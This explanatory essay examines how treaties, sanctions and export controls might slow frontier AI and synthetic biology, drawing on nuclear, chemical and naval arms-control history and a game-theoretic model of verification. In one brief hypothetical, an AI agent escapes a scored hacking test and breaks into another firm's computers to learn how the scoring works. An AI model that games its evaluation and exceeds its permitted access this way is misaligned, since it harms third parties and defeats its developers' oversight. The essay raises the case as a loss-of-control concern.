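# Treaties and Sanctions as Means of Slowing Dangerous AI and Biotechnology

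## What treaties, sanctions and export controls do

Governments that want to slow a dangerous technology beyond their own borders have three main instruments. Treaties are promises between states to limit what they do. Economic sanctions are penalties that one or more states impose, or threaten to impose, on a target for its conduct. Export controls are a state's restrictions to keep certain goods and know-how from reaching certain buyers. Since 1945 governments have used all three against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and a 1987 treaty backed by trade restrictions has phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. More recently, some scientists, officials and campaigners have asked for similar limits on the most capable AI systems and on parts of synthetic biology. How far the older cases can guide policy on these technologies depends first on how each instrument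 works.

### Promises, costs and inputs

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codified the rules for these agreements, covers any such document whatever its title. For example, the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, while the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment only states aspirations. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* gives four tests: the parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, they must be states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, international law must govern the agreement, and it must be in writing. For important agreements, a signature is usually not enough, and a state must also ratify, which means confirming its consent through its own constitutional procedure.

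A state keeps its promise mostly because it expects the others to drop theirs if it doesn't. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a review by the Washington think tank CNAS of attempts to limit weapons from antiquity onwards, argues that armies in wartime hold back because they fear the enemy will reply in kind, and that international disapproval does little to restrain them.

An economic sanction is a restriction on trade, finance or assets that a sender imposes on a state, firm or person to change, limit or condemn what it does. It may cover a whole country, like the US embargo on Cuba, or only named people and companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Are Economic Sanctions?* defines sanctions as the withdrawal of customary trade and financial relations. Krulikowski's definition in *Economic Sanctions* also includes the threat of withdrawal, which makes it better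 because a target may give way before the sanction is imposed. Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, say the threat is more effective than the sanction itself.

A United Nations sanctions resolution needs a majority of the fifteen-member Security Council and no veto from the United States, China, France, Russia or Britain. The Council therefore cannot sanction any of these five against its will, and only single states or coalitions such as the European Union can. A resolution that passes binds every member state, though the UN relies on them to enforce it.

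An export control is a rule that requires a licence before listed goods, software or technology go to certain users or places. Many of the listed items are dual-use, with both peaceful and harmful or military uses. Michel (2023) writes in *EU strategic trade controls and sanctions* that export controls depend on the potential end use of the goods, whereas states use sanctions to exert pressure, often regardless of what the goods are for. An early example of an export control is the list that CoCom, a committee of the United States and its allies, adopted in the 1950s, which barred listed items from going to a Warsaw Pact country unless every member agreed. Such a control can work without persuading the buyer to change course, provided that the controlling states hold most of the supply.

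People usually judge a sanction by whether the target backed down. Giumelli (2016), in *The purposes of targeted sanctions*, traces this habit to what Johan Galtung in 1967 called the naive theory of sanctions, in which economic pain leads to better behaviour. Giumelli also separates the sender's goal from the way the sanction is meant to influence the target. Researchers now distinguish three ways. A sender may try to coerce the target by making it worse for the target to defy than to comply. It may try to constrain the target by limiting its means to act, without trying to change what it wants. Or it may try to signal to the target and to onlookers that a norm exists and that the sender will accept some loss to uphold it.

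One measure can do several of these jobs. Freezing the assets of a man who finances terrorism may persuade him to stop, and it leaves the group he funds with less money if he refuses. Eckert (2016), a former official in charge of dual-use exports, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in *Statement for the Record* that the UN's sanctions on Iran and North Korea aimed mainly to keep goods, technology and finance away from weapons programmes, and partly to change and stigmatise the two governments' behaviour. Constraint is probably the most important aim for slowing a technology, because a laboratory without parts falls behind whatever its government thinks. It also seems more likely to succeed than coercion. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that UN sanctions worked 10% of the time when the aim was to coerce and 27% when it was to constrain or signal.

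### Hard cases

On 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses dual-use exports, announced new controls. Its press release, *Commerce Implements Sweeping Restrictions on Exports to Russia* (2022), set out a policy of denial for semiconductors, computers, lasers, sensors and other items, and extended it to many foreign goods made with US equipment, software or blueprints. It also put 49 Russian military end users under stringent controls. These measures withhold inputs, but they were also clearly punitive. Officials in the press release spoke of "real consequences" and of sending "a clear message", and the formal rule is titled *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022). By contrast, PBS's *What are economic sanctions?* observes that discussions of sanctions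 often leave out general export controls because these are "not punitive".

The restrictions on exports to Russia are best understood as an export control in mechanism and a sanction in aim. Restrictions that would lapse once Russia left Ukraine work as a sanction, while one that would stay on a particular laser until it no longer mattered to any army is an ordinary control. Whether the measures succeeded also depends on how they are classified. Russia fought on and its economy grew by 3.6% in 2023, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which counts against the measures as coercion. But the US deputy treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, said in 2024 that the aim was to slow Russia down, and the growth figure is weak evidence of whether they did that.

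An agreement is a treaty if the states making it intend to create legal duties, whatever the rank of the people who sign it. In 1975 the leaders of 35 states, including Gerald Ford, signed the Helsinki Final Act on security in Europe, which they had drafted so that it would not bind them legally. They circulated it at the UN but did not register it there, a step the UN Charter requires for treaties. Two diplomats, however, can bind their countries by swapping routine letters in an "exchange of notes". CNAS counts non-binding instruments, and even tacit understandings, among the ways states have restrained themselves, but a state that abandons a voluntary accord breaks no law.

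A country can also pause its own research. In October 2014 the US government stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more virulent or easier to spread among mammals. It lifted the pause in December 2017. A domestic pause like this is best treated as a fourth category, separate from treaties, sanctions and export controls. No other state promised anything in return, and the pause had no foreign target and involved no export licence. It most resembles an export control, since the government withheld an input, but here the input was money for its own scientists. The government could only ask privately funded laboratories to join in, and foreign ones were free to carry on. Most treaties would still need a similar domestic measure in each member state to have any effect.

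### What some people want to slow, and why

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time: systems that can write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer without a separate design for each job. A developer makes such a model by training it, which means running a program that adjusts billions of numbers, the parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that this takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about

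6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

A training run of about 6 × 10²⁴ operations would take some 475 years on one chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Developers therefore use thousands of chips at once, and about 5,700 would finish the run in a month. This concentration of hardware is the main reason proposals for limiting AI so often use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

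People want to slow frontier AI largely because they fear losing control of it, especially of artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Developers train a model towards a measurable target, and the model may reach it in a way nobody intended. Suppose a company uses an automatically scored test to measure the hacking ability of its agents (AI models that act on their own with software tools). An agent might find that the surest way to a high score is to break out of the test and into another firm's computers, where it can learn how the scoring works.

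People who want limits would be alarmed by how trivial the agent's motive is in this hypothetical case. The agent needs no hostility towards anyone to cause harm, and a more capable one could do far more damage in pursuit of an equally trivial goal before its developer noticed. A sceptic can fairly reply that the case calls for a better-sealed test environment, which does not require a treaty.

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts and organisms, sometimes using DNA made to order. A customer sends a genetic sequence as a text file, and a company makes the molecule and ships it. The fear is of engineered pathogens, disease-causing organisms altered to spread more easily, kill more often or escape existing vaccines. In 2002 Eckard Wimmer's group at Stony Brook showed that the first step toward making one was possible by assembling infectious poliovirus from pieces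 of ordered DNA, without a natural virus to start from. Because pathogens copy themselves, a leak or an attack that begins with a few infections can reach people on every continent, which a chemical weapon cannot do. It is much less clear how many people have the laboratory skill to turn a sequence into a working weapon, and much of the disagreement about limits is about that number.

Opponents of slowing these technologies argue first that delay would do harm. In January 2020 Moderna's scientists finalized the design of a Covid-19 vaccine within days, working from the virus's published sequence and using the sort of technique that a broad limit on synthetic biology might restrict. If a treatment would save a hundred thousand lives a year, that many people die for each year it is delayed, and nobody can identify them. The same reasoning applies to AI wherever it speeds up medicine or other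 research, and CNAS notes that AI has countless civilian uses.

They also argue that a country that stops while its rival carries on gives up the lead without becoming safer, because someone else will build the dangerous system anyway. History offers some support for this. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a survey of why states negotiate over weapons, notes that Germany and Japan cheated on the naval limits of the interwar years. It also finds that governments often use such talks to compete, as the United States and Britain did when they held Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten of theirs. A country that agrees to a joint slowdown may well be agreeing to stay behind.

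The objection that rivals will pull ahead is strongest against a pause by one country alone. It is weaker if the rival accepts the same limit and each side can check the other, and it barely applies to export controls, which governments often use to keep a lead. The objection about lost benefits is harder to answer, because even a treaty that everybody obeyed would forfeit them. Supporters therefore have to show that the harm they expect to avoid is larger, or draw the limit narrowly enough to spare most of the useful work.

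### Delay, cap or prevent

How much a limit forfeits also depends on what "slowing" means, and people use the word for at least three different things.

To delay a capability is to make it arrive later than it otherwise would. Suppose that a country's training compute grows by a factor *g* each year, and that an export control leaves it at every moment with only 1/*k* of what it would have had. It then reaches any given level of compute later by

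delay = ln *k* / ln *g* years.

With fourfold annual growth, a control that removes three quarters of the target's compute (*k* = 4) delays it by one year, and one that removes fifteen sixteenths delays it by two. Because growth is exponential, even severe restrictions gain only a modest amount of time. These figures apply only if the target never builds its own chip industry. Delay is therefore useful mainly when somebody has a plan for the time gained, such as finishing a defence or negotiating something more durable.

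A cap allows a capability up to a fixed level. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let its signatories keep battleships but limited the number. A ceiling on training compute would also be a cap, but it would limit AI capability imperfectly, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

Preventing a capability means keeping it from existing at all, or from spreading to anyone who lacks it. States have done this with lasers designed to blind people permanently. CNAS attributes part of that success to the ban's narrow scope, because armies may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. When a weapon is uniquely useful, states have usually prevented only its spread to new countries. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty, for example, bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons but leaves five with theirs.

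Supporters of the same limit may disagree about which of these they want. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes how the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union attracted people who hoped for eventual disarmament, people who wanted a stable balance and people who wanted an advantage over the other side. A coalition for slowing AI could easily include both people who would lift a pause once the systems were safe and people who would never lift it.

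The main precedents differ as much in how they are enforced as in what they prohibit. The ozone agreement is called a "protocol" because it adds specific duties to a broader 1985 convention, but it is a treaty like the others.

| Treaty | Forbidden activity | Inspector | Consequence for violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Acquiring nuclear weapons, for all members except the five recognised nuclear states; helping others to acquire them | International Atomic Energy Agency, at civilian nuclear sites in the non-nuclear states | The agency reports to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions |
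| Chemical: Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons; existing stocks must go | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Loss of treaty rights, collective measures by members, referral to the UN in grave cases |
| Biological: Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Developing, making, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons | None | Any member may complain to the Security Council, which may investigate |
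| Ozone: Montreal Protocol (1987) | Making and consuming listed chemicals beyond a shrinking allowance | None; states report their own figures and a committee reviews them | Help with compliance first, then warnings, then loss of treaty rights, including trade in the listed chemicals |

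## When rival states can agree to limit a technology

Rival states rarely agree to limit their arms. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, some 2.2% of world output, and no agreement limited most of that spending. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this odd because two rivals could agree at the outset on the settlement an arms race would eventually produce, and both would save the cost of the race.

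Coe and Vaynman argue that rival states can fail to agree on limits because inspections can reveal too much about their defenses. Fear of secret cheating is an incomplete explanation, they think, because a state that isn't cheating can prove it by allowing inspections. But inspectors who establish that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. Sometimes no level of access is enough to catch cheating without endangering a state that complies.

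### A deal without inspectors

Coe and Vaynman turn this argument into a game between two states that dispute something worth 1 unit in each period of time. One of them, the arming state, could build a new weapon. The other, the monitoring state, wants to prevent that. Each period runs as follows:

1. The monitoring state offers a division of the stakes, or else takes a costly action such as war, a limited strike, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, which ends the game.
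2. The arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also ends in conflict.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest in the weapon. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes public at once, because a newly armed state wants better terms.
4. If the attempt fails, the monitoring state still learns of it with probability τ. It may miss cheating, but it never sees cheating that didn't happen.

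Without a deal, the arming state keeps investing and the monitoring state either puts up with it or fights, so somebody always wastes resources. In a deal, the monitoring state offers better terms than it otherwise would, for as long as it sees no arming. If it relies only on its own spies and satellites, such a deal is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

The right side is what the arming state gains by cheating for one period. *W* is what it can expect in future once it has the weapon, and *V* is what it can expect if the deal collapses while it is still unarmed, so *W* − *V* is the value of the weapon. The state gets that value with probability λ, and only in the next period, so it is discounted by δ, which is slightly below 1. The state pays *k* immediately.

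The left side is what the arming state puts at risk. The surplus, *S*, is the value the two states together save by avoiding arms and conflict, and the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. The square bracket is the probability that the arming state loses that reward, either because its attempt succeeds and everybody sees the result, or because it fails and the monitoring state detects it.

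Suppose δ = 0.95, which makes all the present and future stakes worth 20, and λ = 0.1, *k* = 0.02, *W* − *V* = 3 and *S* = 0.8. The right side is then 0.265. If the detection chance τ is 0.1, the left side is 0.144, so a state gains by cheating and there is no deal. The deal holds once τ is above about 0.28. A chance this low is enough because a cheat would need ten periods on average to succeed and would risk detection in each.

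The required detection chance rises steeply as the weapon becomes quicker to build or more valuable:

| Case, with the other numbers unchanged | Detection chance needed per period |
|---|---|
| λ = 0.1, *W* − *V* = 3 | 0.28 |
| Weapon worth twice as much (*W* − *V* = 6) | 0.69 |
| Attempts twice as likely to succeed (λ = 0.2) | 0.65 |
| Attempts three times as likely to succeed (λ = 0.3) | Even certain detection is not enough |

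Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of a hundred nuclear warheads to need less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads matter much less to a rival that already has a hundred. When λ is 0.3, the arming state is too likely to have its weapon before the other side can respond, and catching it afterwards doesn't help. Coe and Vaynman set such cases aside by assuming that each period is too short for much arming. A period is therefore best understood as the time the monitoring state needs to notice and react. That assumption may well fail for a technology that allows breakout, a rapid move to the forbidden capability.

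### What inspectors give away

If spies and satellites don't reveal enough, the arming state can admit inspectors, which raises τ. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing except whether the state was arming, some level of access short of perfect would always make a deal possible, however tempting the weapon. In practice, the monitoring state may also gain a list of targets or recruit informants during inspections, which would help it in a conflict.

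Let *G* be the amount by which access raises the value of conflict to the monitoring state, compared with what it would get if there were no deal at all. The added security condition, rearranged from Coe and Vaynman's inequality, is

G ≤ S + k/δ − λ(W − V).

The surplus must now be large enough both to stop the monitoring state from attacking with what it has learned and to stop the arming state from expelling the inspectors and then starting to build. With the numbers above, the right side is about 0.52, so no deal exists if the access needed to deter cheating improves the monitoring state's prospects by more than that. The first condition also changes slightly, because the attack that punishes cheating may now come from a state that knows the cheater's secrets. In an extension where both sides can arm and inspect, Coe and Vaynman find that too severe a trade-off on either side rules out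 an agreement.

### Iraq, warships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three rivalries. The first began after the Gulf War of 1991, when UN inspectors went to Iraq to find and dismantle its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Outside intelligence wasn't enough, since Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war, and most of its biological programme came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Although Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003, it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections.

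The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam during the same years. The CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. To confirm that the weapons programmes had ended, inspectors needed to see the palaces where Saddam lived and question the Special Security Office, which both concealed the programmes and guarded him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites like these. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

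The recordings are good evidence of Saddam's motive. Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that, without the threat to his regime, full inspections would have satisfied Washington and prevented the war. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the invasion at modest cost. But the Survey Group worked under an American occupation, so its success is poor evidence of what a sovereign government would accept. Iraq also planned to resume the programmes once the embargo ended, so the inspections would have had to be permanent. A US government that wanted Saddam gone also might not have settled for his disarmament.

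In principle, a neutral inspector could avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state complies. But both sides would have to believe that the inspection team included no spies, and the team in Iraq did include some.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but never armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one "from one source or another". The naval treaties therefore needed no inspectors. Small excesses in tonnage could escape notice, but they mattered little. The powers spent less on big ships for over a decade, but Japan and Germany eventually abandoned the limits.

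Soldiers and aircraft were harder to count, because conscripts could fill an army quickly and a factory for commercial planes could switch to bombers. Inspections would have helped. Allied officials had supervised German disarmament after 1919, and both Britain and France thought that this had worked. But Britain refused to accept inspectors at home because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, a problem the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". It feared that if France found out, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. States probably often have weaknesses they want to hide, and refusing inspections for this reason makes an honest state look guilty.

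In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers with extensive on-site inspection. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately disliked the idea of hosting Soviet inspectors. In 1972 the two countries signed SALT I, which limited similar forces without inspectors. By then, reconnaissance satellites had improved, and the negotiators wrote the limits around what a satellite could see, counting silos and submarines instead of the missiles inside them. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that the comparison isn't clean, since a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, which was reason enough to refuse.

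The second comparison concerns intermediate-range missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night and evade satellites. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Insiders later called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors demand a tour of a Kellogg's cereal plant. American officials decided they couldn't accept it themselves. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections, including permanent monitoring at the gates of one factory on each side. The Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, whose first stages were identical, so American engineers built an X-ray sensor that measured the second stage through the closed canister and showed almost nothing else. Soviet political leaders had also concluded by then that their generals mostly wanted to hide disorder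 and incompetence, which an inspection might expose without changing the balance of power.

This pair is the most useful of the historical tests for anyone designing a new agreement, because better engineering helped ease the trade-off. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman later called what is needed "demonstrable control", meaning that the inspected side can restrict what a tool collects and knows that the restriction works. Without such control, a more powerful sensor can make an agreement harder to reach because it is also more useful for spying. Even the X-ray device caused quarrels after the treaty took effect, when the Soviets complained that its images were several centimetres too large.

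### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 while they negotiated a test ban, but they disagreed about access for inspectors. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), doubts about verification and domestic pressure to resume testing troubled the talks from then on, and the moratorium collapsed when Moscow tested again in September 1961. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Western governments wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016) reports that the Soviets considered instruments outside a country's borders sufficient. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew an earlier offer of three inspections a year and said that the West only wanted to send "NATO spies", according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*.

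The two sides still came close. Washington had suggested 20 inspections a year in 1960. In a letter to Nikita Khrushchev reproduced by the American Presidency Project, John F. Kennedy wrote that his negotiator, Arthur Dean, had mentioned only a figure between eight and ten, down from an earlier demand for twelve to twenty. Kennedy had hoped Khrushchev would make an equivalent move from the two or three that Moscow had earlier indicated it might allow. According to Dean's account in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, a Soviet deputy foreign minister had asked him whether two or three would do. By February 1963 the Americans were asking for seven. In April the Western governments tried to spread a quota over several years, which a newspaper report of the time, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put at 30 inspections in seven years,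 or slightly more than four a year.

The two sides did not close the gap, and in July Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground tests. The three powers concluded it within weeks. The National Security Archive notes that underground testing then became routine, which helped both superpowers keep developing weapons.

The outcome fits the model well. Governments could detect tests in the air, in space and under water without entering each other's territory, and they banned those tests. Underground tests, which needed inspectors, stayed legal. The final gap between the two sides, seven inspections a year against three, fits less well. If seismographs left 70 unexplained tremors a year, seven random inspections would reach one in ten of them, and three would reach about one in 23. Neither figure gives much certainty, and it seems unlikely that four extra inspections would have exposed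 many more Soviet secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach designers of AI agreements, argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt each government would tolerate.

### Silos and fermenters

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the country. A state with a free press and privately owned factories has less to lose from inspectors than one where the army runs the plants and the government hides the condition of the economy. It also depends on the technology. Daley draws on work by Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, who separate two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the forbidden use of a technology from the permitted one, and it determines how much an inspector needs to see. Integration is how deeply the technology is built into ordinary industry and other military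 work, and it determines how much else the inspector will see while checking.

Missile silos are favourable on both counts because they are large and immobile, and few civilian buildings resemble them. Biotechnology is unfavourable on both, since a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley adds that the biological weapons ban lacks inspectors partly because of ordinary political disputes, including over biodefence and export controls.

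Rival states can verify limits on a technology if they can observe it from a distance or if inspecting it reveals few other secrets. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. States can accept these visits because they reveal little about the army or the rest of the country's industry. A tour of a shipyard would reveal a good deal about the rest of the navy, but warships can be recognised from a distance, so states can monitor them without inspectors. A large cluster of AI chips is as conspicuous as a missile silo, but the same chips may serve commercial products, intelligence work and military programmes.

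Negotiators can make a ban easier to check by choosing which step to restrict. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the nuclear material for a bomb with a ban on assembling the bomb. The first is much easier to check, because production needs a few big, slow plants, while assembly could happen quickly on any of many military bases. Negotiators could also forbid the civilian use along with the military one. If the interwar powers had banned all motor vehicles, any tank factory would have been an obvious violation. But they would also have lost the civilian benefits of motor vehicles, and Coe and Vaynman's model doesn't count such losses.

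### What the model leaves out

Many historians blame domestic politics for the failure of arms control talks. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves mostly disagree about how likely cheating is and how much it would matter. If inspections gave away no secrets, a government could adopt the hawks' standard for verification and sign. This seems right for hawks who would accept a treaty that met their standard, but others oppose the treaty itself and would use any remaining doubt as a reason to reject it.

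Daley gives the example, from the test-ban debate, that a state can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off inside a large cavity. How much this would help a state cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban could choose the assumptions most favourable to evasion, then insist that any possibility of cheating ruled out a ban. Meeting each demand for more certainty requires more access, which revives the fear of spies. Governments also bluff. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe at home, because it expected the Soviets to refuse and wanted the moral high ground. A public offer of inspections is therefore weak evidence that a government wants a deal.

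A more serious gap is that the model leaves out disagreement about who would win. Coe and Vaynman argue that even a government that expects to come out ahead should prefer to negotiate for the advantage a race would bring, because this avoids the expense of racing. But the other side must then agree that it would lose. In the model, both states know every quantity and can hide only whether they are arming. Suppose instead that each state overestimates its prospects in a conflict by 0.5, which is 2.5% of the total stakes of 20. Together they now expect 1 unit more than they would really get, which is more than the surplus of 0.8 that made a deal possible. Inspections can't solve this problem, because the states disagree about their prospects in a conflict, not about who is cheating.

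Agreement is harder when the prize may be permanent. The model partly accounts for this, since a state that builds the weapon keeps it. With the numbers used earlier, once the weapon is worth more than about 8.2 of the 20 units, even certain detection in each period fails to deter cheating, and only faster detection and response can help within the model. The model also assumes that each side's chances stay constant. But in a real race, a leader that stops while its rival catches up loses the ability to punish the rival later by pulling ahead again, so it has little reason to trust a promise of future concessions.

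Daley reaches a similar conclusion about frontier AI. If a large enough lead would bring a lasting and decisive advantage, the leading government gains nothing by warning its rival, although the rival would welcome the warning. His proposal that the United States and China declare large training runs in advance therefore applies only to a race in which neither country expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly.

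## Treaties with inspectors: nuclear and chemical weapons

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, states routinely admit foreign inspectors to civilian plants. Inspections under both treaties start from each state's own declarations. Inspectors have become good at checking these, and most known failures involve sites and materials that a state never declared.

### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

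The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) explains that the agency tracks material because it is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. Uranium and plutonium are also rare and radioactive, so they are unusually easy to trace. But civilian plants handle both. Centrifuges enrich uranium by concentrating the isotope U-235, and plutonium forms in the fuel of any ordinary reactor.

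A state reports almost every site where it holds nuclear material and submits the floor plans. The operators keep accounts for each area of a site. Inspectors compare these accounts with what they find by counting, weighing and measuring radiation, and they send samples to laboratories. For each area they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

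A discrepancy well above the measurement error means that material is missing or the records are wrong. Cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has touched stored material between visits, so inspectors don't have to measure all of it again.

The IAEA also has to decide how much missing material matters and how soon it must detect the loss. It defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount a state would need for one bomb. Timely detection means inspecting often enough to discover a diversion before the state could finish a weapon.

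| Material | Significant quantity | Usual interval for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month if separated, three months in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% U-235 or more) | 25 kg of U-235 | One month if fresh, three months in spent fuel |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of U-235 | Twelve months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | Twelve months |

Iran's stockpile shows how the measure works. JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* puts the stockpile at about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains some 265 kg of U-235, or 10 to 11 significant quantities, which agrees with the IAEA's estimate that the uranium would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Baker reports that critics consider the official quantities two to eight times too high, and the intervals too long now that enrichment is faster.

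Inspectors can't measure everything precisely, so they take random samples. Suppose a store holds 500 cans with 0.2 kg of plutonium in each, and the operator wants to steal 8 kg. If he empties 40 cans, an inspector who weighs 28 cans at random has about a 90% chance of finding an empty one. The IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detection with the most sensitive material. If the operator instead takes a tenth of the plutonium from each of 400 cans, an inspector who picks two cans at random will almost certainly get a light one, but will need a precise instrument to detect the loss. The agency therefore makes rough measurements of many containers and precise measurements of a few.

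Accounting works less well where plutonium flows through a plant as liquid or powder. If a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kg a year and the operator can measure the flow only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. In such plants the agency has to rely more on cameras, seals and its knowledge of the layout.

### Iraq's secret plants

Until the 1990s the IAEA concentrated on the sites that states had declared. Its standard agreement with each member gave inspectors very little power to look elsewhere. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections at its declared sites, but it came close to building a nuclear weapon at secret ones.

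In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional extra agreement. A state that accepts it must also report on its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuges and similar equipment, and any nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors may visit these places at 24 hours' notice. With some qualifications, they may also go anywhere else in the country and wipe surfaces to test for particles of uranium or plutonium. Over half of the treaty's non-nuclear members have accepted the protocol.

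The IAEA still has no comprehensive method of its own for finding a secret plant. According to Baker, it depends on tips from national intelligence agencies, which monitor trade in nuclear equipment and study satellite images. Even false declarations can help, because a state that has to lie in detail may contradict itself. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large amounts of barite, a mineral, to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the purpose listed in the shipping documents was acid filtration. Syria had also cancelled the remaining deliveries after a building at Dair Alzour was destroyed. The IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a secret reactor.

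If inspectors cannot verify a state's compliance, the IAEA's board can refer the state to the UN Security Council without proof that it is making a weapon. The treaty itself specifies no penalty.

Baker finds no known major failure of safeguards in states that have the Additional Protocol. The older system repeatedly missed undeclared plants, though all the weapons programmes behind them came to light or ended before they produced a bomb. The protocol's clean record is weaker evidence of its effectiveness than it seems, because some violations may have gone undetected and a state with something to hide can decline the protocol.

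### Nerve agents and ordinary chemistry

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. It defines chemical weapons by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner holds it for a permitted use and in a suitable quantity. For example, a waterworks may keep chlorine to treat water, but filling a shell with it is illegal.

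Each member had to declare its stockpile within 30 days of joining and then destroy it under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Inspectors checked the inventory, sealed the stores and stayed on site while the destruction plants ran. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent, of which Russia held about 40,000 and the United States nearly 28,000. Both missed the final deadline of 2012, Russia by five years and the United States by eleven. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the declared weapons at a plant in Kentucky.

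Routine inspections of industry follow three lists of chemicals, called schedules, with the strictest rules for Schedule 1 and the loosest for Schedule 3. Schedule 1 contains sarin and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use, and a member may keep at most one tonne of them for research, medicine and protection. Schedule 2 chemicals have modest commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks but can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that manufacturers now use to make plastics. Inspectors also visit some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, since these plants might be able to switch products. The host may cover documents and equipment unrelated to the treaty, which limits how much confidential information inspectors see.

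If a member suspects an undeclared site, it may demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The host gets as little as 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival and can't refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection. No member used this power in the convention's first 25 years. A government that demands an inspection may expose its intelligence sources, invite a demand in return and look foolish if the team finds nothing. The power may still deter some cheating, but it is hard to say how much.

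### Would the members have built the weapons anyway?

Only part of the 72,304 tonnes destroyed can be attributed to the convention. The US Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985. In 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each, but the agreement never took effect. The convention probably deserves more credit for getting both countries to eliminate their stocks entirely under outside supervision, and for disarming smaller possessors such as India and Albania.

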